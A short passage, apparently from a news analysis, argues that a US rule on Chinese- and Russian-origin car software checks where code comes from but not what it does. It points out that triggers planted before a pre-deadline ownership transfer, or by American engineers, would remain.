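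The rule could make it harder for the Chinese or Russian government to plant something in an American car through a supplier. But it restricts software based on its origin and doesn't require any test of what the software does. Under an exemption that Jacobs describes, code could stay in use if a Chinese owner transferred it to a non-Chinese company before 17 March. Any trigger planted in that code would still be there after the transfer. The rule also doesn't cover a trigger planted by an American engineer, or a sign error in software written entirely in the United States.
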